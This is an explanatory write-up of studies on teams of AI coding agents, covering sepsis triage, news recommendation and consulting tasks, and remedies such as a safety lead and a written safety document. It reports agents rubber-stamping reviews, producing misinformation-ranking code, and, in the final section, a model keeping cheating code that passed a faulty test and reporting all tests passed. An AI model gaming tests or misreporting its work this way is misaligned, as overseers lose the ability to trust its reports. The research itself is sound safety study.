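Catching 95% of the sepsis cases means treating at least 27 patients, which costs $1,445 on average. The budget covers only 14 patients, so the program can catch at most half of the cases, even if it never treats anyone by mistake. The agents had to decide how to balance catching cases against staying within budget. Their safety score was the share of cases the program caught.

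In some runs, one agent built everything. In others, a manager agent split the work into eight parts and gave each to a coding agent. The coders could not message one another. The manager could read the shared files but had no tools for editing them. All the agents in a team ran on the same model.

The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' did, by about 59 percentage points for Claude Mythos Preview, 36 for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The more capable models had larger gaps on this task.

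A preference for saving money hardly explains how badly the Mythos Preview teams did. One remedy raised their average score by 84 points, and since no score can exceed 100%, their original average was at most 16%. Treating 14 patients at random would have stayed within the budget and caught about 14% of the cases. Many of these teams had probably delivered a program that barely worked.

### Reviewers, a group chat and a safety lead

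Srinivasan and colleagues tried several remedies, including review steps in which a coder could not finish its part until a reviewer had approved it. In one arrangement each coder had its own reviewer, in another the coders reviewed one another, and in a third the manager reviewed everything. The researchers then repeated all three with instructions telling reviewers to test how the work affected the whole system and to send back anything that made the system less safe.

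Another remedy was a group chat for all nine agents. The researchers also tried telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety, or telling coders to report concerns to the manager, who would decide what to do.

The last two remedies were more specific. The manager could appoint one of the eight coders as safety lead, responsible for the finished system and free to change any file. It could also write down the safety requirements for the whole system and share them with the coders before they started.

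The table shows how many points each set-up gained over a team with no remedy.

| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Lead and document |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 | 54 | 54 | 79 | 84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 | 16 | 16 | 23 | 29 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 | −3 | 7 | 38 | 36 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 | 6 | 11 | −1 | 11 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 16 | 19 |

Only the lead and document together reliably brought teams into the range of single agents, including those given an extra reminder about safety. This also held for the worst tenth of runs. None of the six kinds of review closed the gap between teams and single agents, and neither did making every coder responsible.

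An earlier study may help explain why review did so little. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had coding agents approve one another's work, and found that reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve. In one team building a program to recommend news articles, an agent wrote documentation promising to minimise misinformation, while another wrote code that ranked articles higher the more they looked like misinformation. Of the 50 articles the program recommended, 88% were misinformation, compared with 20% in a single agent's version. A reviewer who read only the documentation or only the code could have seen nothing wrong.

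Human double-checks can fail in a similar way. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (2026) cites observations in which nurses carried out over 90% of required medication double-checks, but only about 1% of those checks were fully independent. In most of the others, the first nurse's information or behaviour influenced the second nurse, and those checks did not significantly reduce errors. An AI reviewer that reruns the coder's tests is not checking independently either.

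### News articles and consulting proposals

Srinivasan and colleagues also used the news task. The program had to pick 50 of 90 articles, with at most 5% misinformation and at least 5 million views in total. A full list of 50 could not meet either goal. Only 45 of the articles were genuine, so at least 10% of any full list had to be misinformation, and the 50 most popular articles had only about 4.3 million views in total.

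Mythos Preview had the smallest gap between teams and single agents on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company could not have predicted how a model's teams would behave on one task from their behavior on the other.

The lead and document together again worked best, although Opus 4.6 teams still scored 8 points below a single agent. Across all five models, single agents scored 12.4 points higher than teams with no remedy. Using both the lead and the document recovered 8.5 of those points, and the document alone recovered 5.3. The lead alone recovered 1.5, which could be due to chance, so assigning responsibility achieved little here without written requirements.

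In the ten consulting tasks, teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote proposals for clients. Some clients made harmless requests, while others wanted help with things like predatory lending or getting around sanctions. An AI judge scored the proposals from 1 to 7 against Claude's constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how its models should behave. In place of a safety lead, some teams had an ethics lead outside the normal chain of command with authority over the team.

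Opus 4.1 teams wrote clearly less ethical proposals than a single agent. An ethics lead alone raised their scores above the single agent's, and adding the document raised them further. Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.8 to 0.95 points below a single agent when the prompts put business first. Over half of the single-agent runs in that comparison had no usable score, but a gap of 0.5 to 0.7 points remained in the four tasks with complete data. The gap between teams and single agents was smaller for the other models, so a lead had less to fix.

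### Diffusion of responsibility

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to do less about a problem when others could deal with it. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) let participants overhear what sounded like an epileptic seizure. Some believed that nobody else could hear it, and others believed that one or four more people could. Those who thought others were listening felt less personally responsible and were slower to report it. Personality measures generally did not predict who helped, so the situation seems to have mattered more than differences in character for these participants.

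To look for the same thing in AI agents, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts of each run and note whether any agent had run the complete program on real data and whether any had seen it fail patients. When an agent had seen such a failure, Claude noted whether the agent tried to fix the problem, said another agent should, argued it needed no fixing, or ignored it. Claude had to support each finding with a quotation.

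Mythos Preview teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, discover harm, or try to fix the harm they discovered. Teams with a safety lead behaved much more like single agents. The document alone did not change how often teams tested or found harm. Averaged across the five models, an agent discovered harm in 27% of runs by teams with no remedy. On the news task the figure was 7%, and no Mythos Preview team discovered any harm.

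The comparison even favours the teams, since a test by any one of nine agents counted. Suppose a single agent tests the program in 80% of runs (an invented figure). If nine agents decide independently, the team will test less often than that only if each agent's chance of testing is below

1 − 0.2^(1/9) = 16%

So each agent must be far less likely to test in a team than alone. Some of this difference may have nothing to do with responsibility, because a coder who finishes early may not have a complete program to test. Srinivasan and colleagues also point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its instructions can do harm too.

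### How much testing and fixing explain

If teams do worse because nobody tests or fixes the program, the gap should shrink when researchers compare runs in which agents did those things equally often. Mediation analysis checks this. Srinivasan and colleagues began with a regression that predicted the safety score from the model and the set-up. They then added whether any agent tested the complete program (T), discovered harm (D) and attempted a fix (F), each counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. In percentage points, the result was

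score = model + set-up + 9.6T − 17.6D + 35.8F

A run in which agents tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it scored 27.8 points higher than a similar run in which they did none of these. If they tested the program and found harm but did not try to fix it, the score was 8 points lower, presumably because harm is easier to find in a bad program.

| Set-up | Points gained over a team with no remedy | Points left after allowing for T, D and F | Share explained |
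|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

Testing and fixing therefore account for most of the lead's effect and almost none of the document's. The document seems to have made agents more cautious when writing their own parts, which would explain why the two remedies worked well together.

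In the regression, controlling for testing and discovery reduced the single agent's advantage from 24.1 points to 16.8, and also controlling for attempted fixes reduced it to 3.9. Trying to fix a problem may therefore have mattered more than looking for one. But an agent could attempt a fix only after discovering harm, so the drop to 3.9 partly reflects testing and discovery too.

The researchers randomly assigned the set-ups, but not the testing and fixing. An agent that happened to be cautious in one run might have tested more and also written a program that treated more patients, even if the testing changed nothing. Sonnet 4.6 also had access to each run's final result when it read the transcripts, which could have influenced what it counted as a failure to act, even though it had to provide quotations.

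On the news task, the same three behaviours explained only 16% of the single agent's advantage, and even that 16% could be due to chance. Diffusion of responsibility is a good explanation for the gap on the sepsis task, but something else must account for most of the gap on the news task.

### What a safety lead has to decide

Appointing a safety lead is itself a procedure, because the manager's instructions require it. But the manager specifies a result and leaves the steps to the lead. The lead has to think of running the program, judge whether missing 25 of 28 sepsis cases is acceptable, and work out which file to change. A lead that does these things shows motivated diligence in the behavioural sense.

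The sepsis experiment separates responsibility from expertise better than the trial in which BMJ Open assigned an expert to check manuscripts, because every agent in a team ran on the same model and the lead had no more expertise than the others. The lead also had no pay or reputation at stake. Its safety instructions cannot explain its success, since the safety reviewers had similar ones. Permission to fix other agents' work cannot explain it either, since every coder had that permission when all of them were responsible. The most obvious remaining difference is that one agent was responsible for safety, although the lead's other work may also have left it more room for the job.

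A lead can only do what the model tends to do when it is in charge. The Claude models often tested and fixed the program when they had the whole task, so appointing a lead could bring that behaviour back. But Shen and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 wrote unethical consulting proposals even when it worked alone, and its teams did about the same. Putting one GPT-4.1 agent in charge of ethics would presumably have helped much less.

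Explicit steps can work without a lead if someone already knows what the agents should do. In *Worse Together* (2026), Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. When the agents shared a computing budget, the proportion of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. Adding a team lead improved the results.

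In a simulated clinic, though, instructions were enough to prevent most of the failures. The researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day, act on information that came from other callers, and make the booking before ending the call. Claude Opus 5 teams then booked the urgent patient on time and rebooked the patient who lost the slot in 95% of cases, up from 71%. One agent handling all the callers did both in 84%. The researchers wrote the instructions after studying how the teams failed, much as people write a checklist after an accident.

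### Missed faults and other models

The sepsis score is not a detection rate, because a program can catch every case by treating everyone, at four times the permitted cost. In the mediation analysis, 31% of the runs had a perfect safety score. Mythos Preview teams with a lead and a document beat single agents by 25 points, but their programs may have been more cautious without being better. A seeded-error test, with bugs in several parts of the program, would better compare teams with and without a lead.

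Srinivasan and colleagues also tested only Claude models. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from many developers on problems that no one was specifically responsible for. In one task, a supplier announced that prices would rise on Monday, when an absent colleague's order was due to be placed. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders from the price rise.

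These models failed mostly because they did not notice the problem. In a closer study of six models, the model never noticed the problem in 88 of 91 failures, and it acted in 73 of the 76 runs where it did notice. The bystanders who heard a seizure, by contrast, were aware of the problem but hesitated. An agent assigned to look for such problems might catch many of them, although Wu and colleagues did not test this.

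When the leading models took over code from a weaker model that had cheated to pass a test, they failed in 56 of 165 runs. In 44 of those failures, the cheat was still in the final code, and in many cases the model had pointed it out but left it there. Claude Opus 5.5 once called a faulty test a typo, kept the line that another model had added to pass it, and reported that all tests passed.

In a small follow-up, Wu and colleagues showed the new model exactly what its predecessor had changed. When the predecessor had edited the test, the edit survived in one of 18 runs, down from 17. When it had cheated by writing special code to pass a faulty test, that code still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22.
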